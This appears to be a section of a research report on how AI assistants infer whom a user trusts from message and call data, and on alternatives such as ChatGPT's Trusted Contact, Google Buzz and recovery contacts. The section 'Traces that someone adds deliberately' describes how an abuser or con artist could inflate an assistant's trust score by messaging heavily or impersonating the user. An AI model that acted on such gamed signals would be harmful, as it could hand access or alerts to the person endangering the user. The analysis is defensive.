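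None of these studies compares a current model's inferences from people's real message archives with those people's own ratings of whom they trust. Kim and colleagues say they used film scripts because real dialogue raises privacy problems and is hard to label reliably. Collecting trust ratings would add to the difficulty, since participants would have to say whom they would rely on for each kind of favor. Using real archives would also make their contacts' private messages research data.

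Newer models may well do better on such an archive, especially at connecting clues scattered over several years, but existing comparisons only partly support this. On film dialogue, o3 did better than the older GPT-4o. On the recorded conversations, however, GPT-5.4 scored 65.7% for familiarity, slightly below GPT-5 mini, and fell to 62.2% at its highest reasoning setting. On the ice-breaker transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 7 of the 48 familiar pairs, fewer than the 10 recognized by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

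## Which relationships are misjudged

Systems that estimate closeness tend to misjudge the same kinds of relationships. An accuracy figure doesn't show this pattern because it counts every mistake equally. The cause of a mistake largely determines whether it is a false positive or a false negative, and whether more data would prevent it.

| Cause | Example | Usual error | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
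| Few traces | The oldest friend, who always phones | False negative | Yes, if it covers other channels |
| Contact without closeness | The manager | False positive | Yes, especially message content |
| One-sided friendship | A friend who would not call the user a friend | False positive, hidden by the user's own rating | Only data from the other person |
| Change | The former partner | False positive for the old tie, false negative for a new one | Partly, after a delay |
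| Unfamiliar group | A couple in their sixties | Either | Partly |
| Closeness without safety | An abusive partner | None in the estimate of closeness | Only data about danger |
| Inflated traces | Someone who messages the user in order to look close | False positive | Only data this person can't produce |

### Close people who leave few traces

People who matter to a user usually appear somewhere in the user's data, but often in only one channel. Kqiku and Reinhardt repeated their test of relationship types without one channel at a time. Leaving out email removed 623 of the 1,484 contacts from the data, phone calls 313, messaging apps 108 and texts 98. Each of these contacts had no recorded communication through the other three channels, so 1,142 contacts (77%) used a single channel during about four weeks of logging.

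Most of the email-only contacts were probably acquaintances and colleagues, and missing them would do little harm in a crisis. Missing the 313 who only phoned is more serious. A month of data from Dwarakanath and colleagues gives an idea of who such people are. Their app recorded no instant messages from 17 of the 36 relatives and no calls with 55 of the 71 hobby contacts.

Living together causes the same error, because people who share a home have less reason to text each other. In *Measuring social integration and tie strength with smartphone and survey data*, Dissing, Lakon and colleagues (2018) compared a month of call and text logs with what 737 Danish students said about their contact with parents, siblings, partners and friends. The logs and the students' answers overlapped considerably, though the researchers compared each student's totals, not individual relationships. When a student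 lived with someone, the researchers automatically assigned that relationship the highest level of contact to avoid missing a strong tie. An assistant could do the same, but it would first have to ask who lives in the home or work it out from location data.

Call logs that cover only a short period can miss old friends. In a 2013 discussion on Videohall, a site where research trainees presented their work in short videos, one trainee blamed some of his model's errors on Android, which then stored only the latest 500 calls. Most of his participants' logs went back six months at most. He explained that a user might still want to share things with a close friend from high school whom she now rarely phones, but the log would not show it. With such a limit, calls with frequent contacts also displace calls with infrequent ones. Someone with ten calls a day fills the log in 50 days, so a friend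 who phones every three months may not appear in it.

Data from more channels and over longer periods would reduce most of these errors, but would help least with people the user mainly meets in person.

### Contacts who leave many traces without being close

Across all channels, the participants in Kqiku and Reinhardt's study communicated far more with relatives and friends than with anyone else. In email, the order is reversed. These averages follow from the totals for 15 participants:

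| Type of contact | Calls and messages per contact, all channels | Emails per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 57 | 1.7 |
| Friends | 43 | 0.7 |
| Colleagues | 14 | 2.9 |
| Acquaintances | 6 | 2.5 |

The average colleague accounted for about four times as many emails as the average friend. Which relationships an assistant overrates therefore depends partly on which accounts it can read. In January, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that lets Google's assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Gmail is the main source of direct conversation among these, and it may well contain more messages from the user's manager than from their friends.

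Gemini reads emails instead of just counting them, which should help. But Woodward warns of a similar mistake with photos. From hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course, Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son. An assistant could just as easily misread a hundred photos of the user with a colleague at conferences as a sign of trust.

Short-lived contacts also receive a large share of people's communication. *The stability of transient relationships* (Vergara Hidd, López and colleagues, 2023) studied mobile phone relationships in Britain, the United States and Italy in which the calls stopped at least 60 days before the data ended. Even when contacts with fewer than three calls were excluded, these relationships received about 45% of communication in the British group, 27% in the American group and 17% in the Italian group. *The rhythms of transient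 relationships* (Vergara Hidd, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that most such relationships in the British and Italian data lasted less than 60 days. Some may have been intense while they lasted, but few users would want to give account access to someone they had phoned for six weeks.

Landlords, paid carers and opponents in a dispute can all produce this pattern. A tenant arguing about a deposit may write to her landlord every day for two months, but a model that reads the messages should easily recognize him as a landlord. A carer is harder to identify because she may text before every visit for years, so the regular contact that distinguishes a sister from a builder doesn't distinguish a sister from a carer. Some people also grow close to the person who helps them wash and dress, so the assistant may have to ask whether they trust her.

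Software can also attribute one person's relationships to another. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the same feature, reports that Gemini may mistake a family member's interests for the user's when they share a household account. The same error could make a husband's best friend look like his wife's. Dwarakanath and colleagues describe single entries, such as "parents", that cover several people. A woman may confide in her mother and avoid her father, but the entry gives both the same score.

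### Friendships that only one person recognizes

A user's own rating, the usual ground truth, is good evidence of how she feels but much weaker evidence of how the other person feels. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues asked 84 students on a management course to score one another from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends") and to predict the scores they would receive. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as friendship.

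When students named someone as a friend, they expected that person to name them back in 94% of cases. Only 53% of the friendships (413 of 775) were mutual.

The 53% is probably the share of pairs that were mutual, not the share of nominations that were returned. Returned nominations come in twos, so a count of them would be even, and 413 is odd. If 413 pairs were mutual and 362 were one-sided, the students made 2 × 413 + 362 = 1,188 nominations, of which 826, or 70%, were returned. The 70% figure is more relevant to an assistant that starts from a user's list of friends, and it is still far below the 94% that the students expected.

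Almaatouq and colleagues found the same pattern in five other datasets from universities in America, Europe and the Middle East, in which 34% to 53% of friendships were mutual. By the same calculation, people returned 51% to 70% of nominations. The lowest figure comes from data that Eagle, Pentland and Lazer collected at MIT, where 28 of 82 friendships were mutual. Their claim to infer 95% of friendships from phone data therefore needs another qualification, because in many of the friendships in such data, only one person named the other as a friend.

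The students' scores for their classmates correlated 0.95 with the scores they expected in return, but only 0.36 with the scores they actually received. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the first correlation seems to include classmates who barely knew each other, whose scores were easy to predict, while the second covers only pairs in which at least one person had named the other as a friend. The researchers suggest that status explains one-sided friendships, since people like to name higher-status classmates as friends and those classmates can be choosy.

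If a model reproduces a user's list of ten friends perfectly, its precision against her ratings is 100%. But if people return 70% of friendship nominations, about three of the ten would not call her a friend. Some of those three might still help in an emergency, and the people she trusts most are probably more likely than average to return the friendship. In one residential community, people rated their closeness at an average of 4.7 out of 7 in mutual friendships and 3.9 in one-sided ones. A test against the user's ratings can't detect these false positives. It also can't detect the opposite error, in which the model leaves out a neighbor who would gladly come over but whom she has never thought of as a friend.

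Whether a friendship is mutual may also affect how much a friend can help. Almaatouq and colleagues analyzed an experiment in which 76 people tried to become more active while two "buddies" could see their progress and, in some cases, earned money from it. Buddies whose friendship with the participant was mutual had the strongest effect on the participant's activity. Buddies who considered the participant a friend, but were not considered one in return, also had a clear positive effect. Buddies whom only the participant considered a friend had no clear effect. The difference between the two one-sided groups was about as large as its statistical uncertainty, and the experiment measured encouragement to exercise, which differs from help in a crisis. Still, the result suggests that an assistant looking for a helper should consider how the helper feels about the user.

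The user's own data contain some evidence of this, such as who starts conversations and who answers. How researchers summarize it matters. Fudolig, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020), in *Link-centric analysis of variation by demographics in mobile phone communication patterns*, measure the balance of calls between two people as

|in − out| / (in + out)

which is 0 for perfect balance and 1 if only one person ever calls. If the woman calls a friend 60 times and he calls her 20 times, the result is 40 / 80 = 0.5. If he calls 60 times and she calls 20 times, it is also 0.5. Keeping the sign would preserve the difference between a friend she pursues and one who pursues her. Even then, some people simply dislike making calls. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest predicting the direction of a friendship from the shape of the whole network, but an assistant on one phone sees only a small part of that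 network.

### Relationships that have ended

Old messages can still look like evidence of closeness after a break-up, an estrangement or a death. Google warned about this when it launched Personal Intelligence. Woodward wrote that Gemini may struggle with "relationship changes, like divorces", and Venkatachary added that it won't always detect a death in the family. In one of Venkatachary's examples, the model suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Both described a test version that ran on Gemini 3, so later versions may make fewer such mistakes.

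The way the system selects data may contribute to the problem. According to Venkatachary, a user's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude more than Gemini 3 can read at once, so the system picks out the pieces that seem relevant. Ten years of marriage might leave thousands of emails and photos, while the divorce might leave only a few letters from a lawyer. If the system doesn't retrieve any of those letters, the model gets evidence of the marriage but not of the divorce.

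Users can correct Gemini, but Venkatachary says it sometimes overlooks corrections. In his example, a user says she doesn't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse. That mistake is a minor annoyance, but even one like it would be serious if a user had told her assistant that she had left her husband.

One remedy is to give older messages less weight. Suppose an assistant halves the weight of each message every 30 days, and the woman and her former partner exchanged 50 messages a day until she left. His weighted total would then be about 50 × 30 / ln 2, or 2,160. After six months without contact, it would fall to about 34. Her oldest friend, who has four calls a year with her, averages about 0.5. If a call counts the same as a message, the former partner ranks above the friend for about a year after the woman leaves. Counting days with any contact, instead of messages,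 shortens this to about six and a half months.

Halving the weights every week would remove him much sooner, but it would also leave the friend with almost no weight between calls and favor whoever has written most in the past fortnight, such as the landlord. None of this would remove him if he kept writing to her.

Call frequency gives little warning that a relationship is about to end. Vergara Hidd and colleagues found that in relationships lasting more than about two months, the average number of calls stayed roughly level from the first few days until just before the last call. These are averages, so calls may well have dwindled in some individual cases. Earlier studies had found that emotional closeness fades gradually. If it usually fades while calls continue, an assistant relying on call logs would overestimate closeness towards the end and could recognize the ending only once the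 calls had stopped.

How long a silence must last before it suggests that a relationship has changed depends on the relationship. A week without a message would be unusual for a couple who write every hour, while three months would be normal for an old friend. Earlier research cited by the same group found that only about 3% of relationships resumed after six months without calls. Six months of silence is therefore good evidence that the calls have stopped for good, though the two people may still be close. Reading the messages could reveal a break-up on the day it happened, if someone wrote about it.

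A system that relies on long histories makes the opposite error with new relationships, underestimating how much the user trusts someone. Because a partner of three weeks has a short record, the system will rank him below people the user has stopped seeing, though this caution is useful when deciding who gets access to the user's accounts.

### Users unlike those in the training data

A model learns which communication patterns suggest closeness from the people in its training data, who were students in many of these studies. Communication habits change with age, so the same model can make different mistakes for a user of 25 and a user of 65.

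Fudolig and colleagues tested this with the records of one European phone company from January to July 2007. They selected 256,117 pairs in which each person was the other's most-called contact. A model had to identify pairs of opposite gender with an age difference of less than 20 years. Many of these were probably couples, though the records don't show this. The model received 175 measures of calls, texts and shared contacts, but not the people's ages or genders.

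Its overall accuracy was 67%, compared with 61% for always giving the more common answer. The results for people of similar age show a much larger problem:

| Age of the younger person | Opposite-gender pairs classified correctly | Same-gender pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 18–28 | 86% | 38% |
| 29–45 | 75% | 50% |
| 46–55 | 40% | 69% |
| 56–79 | 23% | 80% |

The model misclassified most pairs of young same-gender friends as opposite-gender pairs, and it missed more than three-quarters of the opposite-gender pairs in the oldest group. The researchers suggest that younger couples call each other often and regularly, while older couples focus more on their children. An assistant that learned from younger couples might therefore fail to recognize a woman's husband of 40 years. The test covered the type of relationship, not its closeness, and all these pairs were probably close.

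Retraining the model on the oldest group alone corrected much of the imbalance. The retrained model recognized 60% of opposite-gender pairs and 55% of same-gender pairs, which raised its accuracy for this group from 43% to 58%. Always answering "opposite" would still have been more accurate, because about 65% of the group's test pairs were of opposite gender.

More records of the same kind would barely have helped. Accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 training pairs, and Fudolig and colleagues estimated that no model could exceed 68% with these 175 measures. They based this estimate on a very simple classifier that gives each pair the label of the most similar pair in the training data. If its error rate is E, then with enough data the lowest possible error rate for any classifier is at least

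(1 − √(1 − 2E)) / 2

The ceiling of 68% corresponds to an E of about 0.435, which means that even the most similar pair had a different label more than 43% of the time. Many couples and pairs of friends have nearly identical call records, and only another kind of information could tell them apart.

Liu, Nicholas and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for phone-based relationship estimation*, predicted people's roles in each other's lives for a varied sample of phone users. Their model had an F-measure of 0.62 with communication records alone and 0.68 with demographic and location data added, a useful but modest improvement. They also examined how the ages of the people in the training data affect predictions, and they argue in the paper's subtitle for considering "population heterogeneity".

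A person's age also affects how quickly their record goes out of date. *Temporal social network modeling of mobile connectivity data with graph neural networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that younger people have larger networks and replace their contacts faster than older people do. An assistant that gives old messages the same weight for everyone may count too many of a student's former friends as current, or drop a retired user's friends too soon.

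### Close people who are dangerous

A system can estimate closeness correctly and still choose the wrong person, because the person closest to a user may be the one hurting her. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) is a qualitative study with 89 participants of how abusive partners use technology to intimidate, threaten, monitor, impersonate and harass. Many of the methods required little technical skill. Often the abuser used the victim's phone or account just as its owner would. The study can't show how common such abuse is among an assistant's users.

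Ordinary security measures can miss the danger from an abusive partner. Bellini, who writes about intervention programs for such partners, notes that people who design protections against phishing and fraud mainly think of attackers who want money. A partner who wants control may already know the password or be able to demand it.

Heavy messaging can be a means of control. Suppose a man insists that his partner tell him where she is every half hour from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. He sends 30 messages a day and she sends 30 replies, which comes to 1,800 messages in a month and an imbalance of 0 on Fudolig and colleagues' measure. Most of the methods in this report treat such frequent, regular and balanced contact as a sign of a strong relationship. They may even be right that the relationship is strong, since she may feel close to him as well as afraid.

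Message counts can also mislead when a woman leaves an abusive partner. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. A couple who live together may send each other few messages. Once she has moved out, he can no longer talk to her at home, and he may write dozens of times a day. A model based on message counts would then rank him higher than before she left.

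An assistant can also misjudge relatives and carers who take money from an older person. A son may phone his mother every day, drive her to the doctor and look after her bank card. He will probably appear in her data more than anyone else, whether or not he is stealing from her. She may also name him as the person she trusts most, so asking her would not reveal any theft either.

A better model of closeness would make these choices worse, because it would identify the partner or the son more reliably. Looking for evidence of danger might help, such as threats, a blocked number, an email about a court order or an unexplained bank transfer. An assistant that finds such evidence has good reason to exclude the person, however close he is. Finding none is much less informative, especially if she knows he reads her messages.

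### Traces that someone adds deliberately

Anyone who can message a user can add to the data an assistant uses to estimate closeness. The risk of manipulation is greatest when the assistant counts what other people send. An assistant that saw only incoming instant messages, like the app that Dwarakanath and colleagues built, could raise a contact's score even if the user never replied. The researchers were studying ordinary communication and had no reason to expect manipulation, but people have a reason to inflate their scores when an assistant grants access based on those scores.

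Counting only what a user sends, as Jones and colleagues did on Facebook, makes it harder for an abuser to appear to be someone she trusts. But if he can use her phone, he can send himself messages from her account, and these look the same in the log as messages she wrote. Freed and colleagues include impersonation among the abuses they describe.

Correctly inferring whom a user trusts doesn't protect her from a con artist who spends months winning her affection. She writes back willingly, confides in him and would rate him as close, so the assistant is right to infer that she trusts him, and further messages only strengthen that inference. Checking whether her other friends and relatives know him is more useful, since he can't easily create those connections by himself. But a genuine new friend would often fail this check because he hasn't met them yet.

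## Contacts chosen by the system and contacts named by the user

Asking a user whom she trusts would keep most managers, landlords and former partners off the list of trusted contacts, but it will not expose a con artist, because she may well name him herself. Google launched a social network called Buzz in 2010 without asking users whom they trusted, and thousands of people complained.

### Google Buzz

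Google launched Buzz inside Gmail on February 9, 2010, and automatically set new users up to follow the people they emailed and chatted with most. Jackson (2010), Buzz's product manager, explained in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* that Google wanted people to get started quickly, without having to "peck out" a social network from scratch.

The list of people a user followed could also appear on her public profile. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, pointed out in a complaint that anyone looking at a new user's list could tell whom she wrote to most, because people knew how Google compiled the lists. EPIC's *Consumer Cases* describes the complaint.

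Geek Feminism's *Who you speak to and where you are* (2010) quotes the account of a blogger who wrote as Harriet Jacobs. She used her private Gmail address to write to her boyfriend and her mother. Her third most frequent contact, far behind them, was her abusive ex-husband. Other frequent contacts were his friends, or hostile men who wrote to her blog's address, which forwarded to the same inbox.

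She believed that Buzz had given all of them access to her comments in Google Reader, a news-reading service, where she had never hidden her location or workplace from her boyfriend. Google soon told her that it had not shared her protected items, despite appearances, so the exposure was probably smaller than she feared. The ranking was still wrong in the way that mattered to her. A rule that takes a fixed number of top contacts has to fill every place, even if the user has far less contact with everyone after the second person.

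A commenter on the post said that Buzz counted someone as a frequent contact only if the user also wrote to them. That rule would exclude a harasser the user never answers, but not a former husband she has to write to about money or childcare.

Revealing a user's contacts could also harm the contacts themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Agrees to 20 Years of Privacy Audits* quotes the official complaint against Google, which mentions clients of lawyers and mental health professionals, as well as people against whom users had restraining orders. A patient may mind a great deal about appearing in a therapist's visible email contacts, even if the therapist does not. Buzz also missed people. Willison (2010), a software developer, quoted a user whose best friends did not show up because they rarely emailed.

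Four days after the launch, Google announced that Buzz would only suggest people to follow, and that users would follow nobody until they had seen the list and clicked a button. The change was live for new users by February 18. *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback* (Jackson, 2010) reported that tens of millions of people had looked at Buzz in its first two days, before the change. Google promised existing users a similar review over the next couple of weeks, but the confirmation page did not arrive until April 5, eight weeks after the launch (Jackson, 2010, *Confirm your Buzz settings*).

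The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Google in March 2011. It alleged that Google had used information people gave for email to build a social network, although its privacy policy promised to ask first. Some users who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" had still ended up in parts of Buzz. The settlement, which was not an admission of wrongdoing, required a comprehensive privacy program and independent audits every two years for 20 years. According to Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration*, Google agreed in a separate class action to set aside $8.5 million for groups that promote privacy education.

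The order would also require Google to get a user's "express affirmative consent" before changing a product in a way that shared her information with third parties contrary to its earlier promises, according to the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011). The protected information included contact lists. Commissioner Thomas Rosch accepted the settlement but had serious doubts about this rule. He noted that Google had promised to seek consent but had not promised that users would have to opt in, and that the rule covered every Google product for two decades.

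The case was about deception and consent, so it did not establish how accurate a guess about someone's relationships has to be. Honest notice would have addressed most of the charges, but the system would still have ranked the ex-husband third. The consent rule covers sharing, so it would not by itself prevent a company from ranking a user's contacts privately.

### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, launched Radar, an app that treated a person's Twitter followers as potential helpers. Anyone could sign up. The app scanned the tweets of every account the user followed and emailed the user when it found phrases suggesting distress. Samaritans did not ask the people who wrote the tweets for permission or notify them.

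Critics objected that followers can include stalkers, bullies and former partners, who could use the alerts to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were already public, but without the alerts a hostile follower would have had to keep reading them to notice such a moment. The charity suspended the app after nine days and closed it for good in 2015.

Buzz started from email that two people had exchanged, which is better evidence of a relationship than the Twitter follows Radar used. People can usually follow someone on Twitter without that person's agreement, so a follow is poor evidence that the two are close and worse evidence that the person followed trusts the follower. Radar also let followers choose to receive alerts without giving the person in distress a say.

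### How Trusted Contact works

With ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, the user rather than the system chooses the contact, and the contact has to agree.

In the settings, the user enters one adult's name and email address, and preferably a phone number. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends choosing someone the user knows well, can be honest with and can usually reach, and suggests talking to that person first. This advice covers both benevolence and availability, while a closeness score would at best capture benevolence.

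ChatGPT then sends the person an invitation that explains the role. If they decline or don't respond within a week, the user can choose somebody else. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says the user learns only that the person is unable to take part, which makes it easier to refuse. The user cannot reinvite someone who has declined. A contact who has accepted can withdraw later by writing to OpenAI's support staff, though this may take up to a week.

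Once the contact has accepted, an alert involves four further steps:

1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch with that person herself and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
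4. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The warning in the second step always comes before human review. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user receives no warning, nobody reviews that conversation for this purpose and her contact does not hear about it. Buzz users, in contrast, often found out what Google had done only afterwards.

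The message names the user, says she discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, and asks the contact to reach out. It does not include her chats. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks the contact to check in, listen and help her find further support, and to consider contacting another person she trusts if she doesn't answer. It also says the contact is not responsible for her safety.

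OpenAI stresses that this is not an emergency service. Each account can have only one contact, so an alert sent at midnight to a friend who turns his phone off at ten won't be seen until morning. If an account could have three contacts, and each independently had a 70% chance of seeing an alert within an hour, the chance that at least one would see it in that time would be 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%. But three people would then know something that the user may have wanted only one to know.

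Trusted Contact also covers only suicide. If the woman in the earlier example is in danger from her former partner, the feature will not alert anyone, even if she has named her oldest friend as her contact.

A controlling partner can insist that a user name him as the one contact OpenAI allows. She can remove him at any time, but OpenAI then notifies him. If he asks why, she may be able to avoid admitting that she removed him, because OpenAI tells removed contacts on its help page that there can be several reasons, including ineligibility. Keeping him is also risky, since he could use an alert about suicide against her in a custody dispute.

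### Why people may not name anyone

A feature that requires users to name a contact protects only those who know about it. NPR found in September that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention Trusted Contact. A colleague then set up a new account, and the setup process never mentioned it either. When asked about the feature by voice, the chatbot replied that the user might be thinking of another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after the reporter insisted.

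OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. This suggestion comes late, because the contact still has to accept an invitation before any alert can go out. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

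OpenAI described uptake as "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures, so it is impossible to tell whether most people at risk have a contact or hardly any do.

Some experts thought the approach was promising. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her organization had run focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. The participants wanted a way to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they were in peer support groups and had already talked to others about suicide.

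Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was less sure about people who had told no one. Many people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anybody. A trained clinician can talk this through with a patient and help identify the right contacts. Lockman doubted that a chatbot could do the same, though she thought the feature might give some people another way to get support.

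NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. She died before Trusted Contact existed. An assistant that inferred closeness might well have picked her mother or her best friend. An alert might have helped, but it would also have revealed what she had chosen to keep from them. Nobody can know whether she would have named either of them if ChatGPT had asked her months earlier.

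### Recovery contacts for locked accounts

Companies also ask users to name people who can help them get back into a locked account. These contacts need to be reachable and able to recognize the user, and they must not help an impostor, but they do not need to be good at comforting people.

Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009), in *It's Not What You Know, but Who You Know*, tested such a system. Account holders appointed trustees in advance. A locked-out user then had to contact them and collect recovery codes, which trustees were supposed to hand over only after making sure who was asking. Of the 19 participants who called their trustees, 17 (89%) regained access. That figure leaves out those who never called, and with so few people the true rate could plausibly range from about 67% to 99%. Participants also needed reminding of whom they had appointed.

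When the researchers tested attacks, emails from impostors mostly failed to get codes out of trustees. Phone calls from people close to the account holder were a greater threat, and the researchers concluded that the system needed stronger protection against them. Even a correctly chosen trustee may therefore give a code to the wrong person, because someone willing to help the user may also help a caller who convincingly claims to be acting on the user's behalf.

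Apple has offered recovery contacts since 2021 and Google since 2025. Apple's contact reads out a code from their own device, and Google's confirms a number that the locked-out user gives them. Neither contact gets access to the account, which limits the damage if the user chooses badly, although a contact who also knows the user's other details could still try to use the process against them. Apple allows up to five contacts and Google up to ten, so one unreachable friend matters less than it does for Trusted Contact.

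### Showing the user the evidence

Some systems infer relationships but leave the decision to the user. In 2012, Christin and colleagues proposed software of this kind that suggests privacy settings based on phone data. A wrong suggestion does no harm if the user notices the error before accepting.

In *Soulmate or Acquaintance?* (2013), Kim, Gligor and colleagues applied the idea to judging people online. Suppose Alice gets a friend request from someone who says he is Bob. She could ask him for a diagram of Bob's contact with Carol, whom Alice already knows. An impostor would have trouble producing one because Bob's phone would digitally sign the real diagram.

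The researchers opposed letting software make the decision because people differ in how readily they trust, and because trust depends on the matter at hand, such as babysitting or renting out a room. Software often doesn't know which matter the user has in mind. The researchers also rejected a single closeness score, because it hides details that could change the decision and an attacker might find ways to raise it.

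The researchers drew 12 diagrams, showed them to 19 volunteers and kept four of the best-liked. They then tested those four online and analyzed the answers of 96 people, who had to imagine choosing guests for a friend's surprise party.

| What the diagram showed | Questions answered correctly | Average rating for accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of contact, as bars for each person | 92.5% | 5.1 |
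| Frequency of contact, as a line | 90.9% | 5.2 |
| Rank among the person's friends over time | 96.7% | 5.7 |
| Time spent together and number of places visited | 99.0% | 5.0 |

Participants understood the last diagram best but gave it the lowest rating for accuracy. It would still be useful to an assistant because it would show that the woman spends a lot of time with her manager in very few places, while she might see a close friend in many.

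The diagram of ranks over time received the highest rating for accuracy, and participants also preferred it for most other uses, including finding a babysitter. But the diagram relies on software's ranking of a person's friends, which may be wrong, so someone who reads it perfectly can still be misled.

The high comprehension scores show only that people could read the diagrams, not that the diagrams improved their decisions. Participants answered questions about fictional people, such as when two of them had last been in touch, and the researchers assumed that the underlying data were correct. Inviting the wrong guest to a party is also much less serious than hiring the wrong babysitter. Some volunteers in the first study worried about their own privacy, and three said that a partner might be upset to see a friend with a stronger tie.

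An assistant could show a user her own data without exposing it to strangers. It could tell the woman that it suggested her former partner because of messages that stopped in May, and she would see the mistake at once.

### The case for asking and the case for inferring

A user who names her own contacts can draw on knowledge that may never appear in any record. She might know, for example, that her brother repeats secrets and that her oldest friend would come over at midnight. The person she names can also refuse the role, whereas someone the assistant chooses by inference may receive frightening news without warning.

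The phone study by Trapp and colleagues provides a rough comparison of the two approaches. Participants gave higher trust ratings to contacts they had marked as favorites than to contacts selected by a rule based on call and message logs. People don't choose favorites only for trust, so asking them directly whom they trust might work even better. But only about half the participants had marked any favorites.

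The main argument for inference is that it covers people who have never opened the settings and can take account of a new friendship or a break-up without the user editing a list. A contact the user named five years ago may be a husband she has since left. The main weakness of inference is that the user may not learn of an error until the wrong person has received an alert.

How much coverage is worth depends on the harm that a wrong alert does. Suppose 1,000 people are in crisis, 10% of them have named a contact, and 90% of those contacts are good choices. Naming then produces 90 good alerts and 10 bad ones. Suppose that inference picks a good contact for 60% of people. It produces 600 good alerts and 400 bad ones. If a good alert is worth 1 and a bad one costs h, the totals are

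naming: 90 − 10h

inference: 600 − 400h

Inference and naming have the same net benefit when a bad alert does about 1.3 times as much harm as a good alert does good (h = 510 / 390). Above that ratio, naming is better, although it helps far fewer people. Above 1.5, inference is worse than sending no alerts.

The figures are invented, but they show why it matters that NPR's testers never saw an invitation to use Trusted Contact. If half of the 1,000 people had named someone, with the same share of good choices, naming would be worth 450 − 50h. Inference would be better only if a bad alert did less than about 0.43 times as much harm as a good alert did good. Persuading more people to name a contact could therefore help more than moderately improving the model would.

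Neither approach solves the problem of coercion. A controlling partner can demand that a woman name him as a trusted contact, and he can also contact her so often that a model chooses him.

### Whether people correct suggestions

An assistant could combine the two methods by suggesting likely contacts and asking the user to choose. This helps only if the user considers the suggestions. When Google replaced automatic following in Buzz with suggestions, Search Engine Land's *Google Apologizes, Continues To Tweak Buzz* noted that the whole list was preselected, so a user who clicked straight through would follow the same people as before. EPIC objected that the suggestions still came from frequent contacts and that users still had to block unwanted followers themselves.

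Two readers who commented on Geek Feminism's post had seen a confirmation screen. One had undone most of the connections, and the other warned that many people confirm things without reading them.

Only about 11% of the people who tried We Meddle, Gilbert's Twitter site, both corrected a list and saved one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, and some may have lost interest before saving anything, so the figure does not show how many mistakes people let through. A company should therefore be wary of treating a lack of corrections as proof that its guesses are right.

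Experiments on defaults give stronger evidence, though about a different decision. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people were non-donors unless they opted in, 42% chose to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. With no default, 79% agreed to donate.

When an assistant asks a user to choose contacts, it is safer to leave every box unchecked and ask a question that states the purpose, such as "Who should hear from us if you may be in danger?" The assistant can still list likely people first, so the user doesn't have to search through hundreds of entries. It should also let the user add anyone it missed, which We Meddle did not allow.

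If the assistant asks the woman to choose from a list of suggested helpers, a partner who checks her phone would see whom she is likely to turn to. She may also choose differently while he is in the room, and the assistant would record that choice as if she had made it freely.

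## From an estimate to an action

Even an assistant that knew exactly how the woman was related to everyone in her phone would have to decide what it may tell each of them. Her brother is close to her, but anything he learns about her health will reach their parents. Three recent benchmarks test this decision on its own by giving language models the recipient's identity.

### Who may hear what

*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a privacy layer for assistants that answer other people's questions on a user's behalf. The user writes a policy that assigns a level to each contact, from the inner circle to the general public, and to each category of information. The inner levels have separate branches for private life and work. By default, the assistant may share a fact with a contact who is close enough for its level and belongs to the right branch. The policy allows exceptions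 for particular facts, and a ban always overrides a permission. The assistant does not share information that fits no category.

When someone asks a question, the software finds the relevant facts and removes any that the person isn't allowed to hear. If the answer combines several facts, the strictest level among them applies. A language model then writes a reply from the remaining facts.

The researchers tested the system on EP-Bench, a set of ten invented life stories in Chinese, each covering roughly 7 to 18 months of chats, posts and notices. In one story, a livestreamer tells her family that she earns very little. The question is who may learn both her true income and the cover story. A model that read the full conversations chose her father and another contact, but she had permitted only one friend to know. In another story, a teacher may discuss a troubled pupil with two colleagues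 but not with his wife. Ranking contacts by closeness, even perfectly, would give the wrong answer in both stories.

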